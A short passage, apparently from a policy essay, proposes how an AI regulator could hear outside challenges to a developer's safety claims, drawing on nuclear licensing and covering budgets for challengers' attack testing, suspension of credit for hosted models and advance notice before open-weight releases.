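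In nuclear licensing, people whose interests a plant may affect can ask for a hearing, and one way to show such an interest is to live near the plant. Proximity can't serve that purpose for an AI model, so a regulator would do better to judge a challenge by its evidence than by who brings it. The developer should be able to reply, for instance if the challenger exceeded the agreed budget.

If a challenge succeeds against a hosted model, the regulator can suspend the credit and require the developer to switch the missing safeguard back on while testers investigate. For an open-weight model, the regulator would need to publish its provisional decision and invite challenges long enough before the release for an outside team to run a serious attack.
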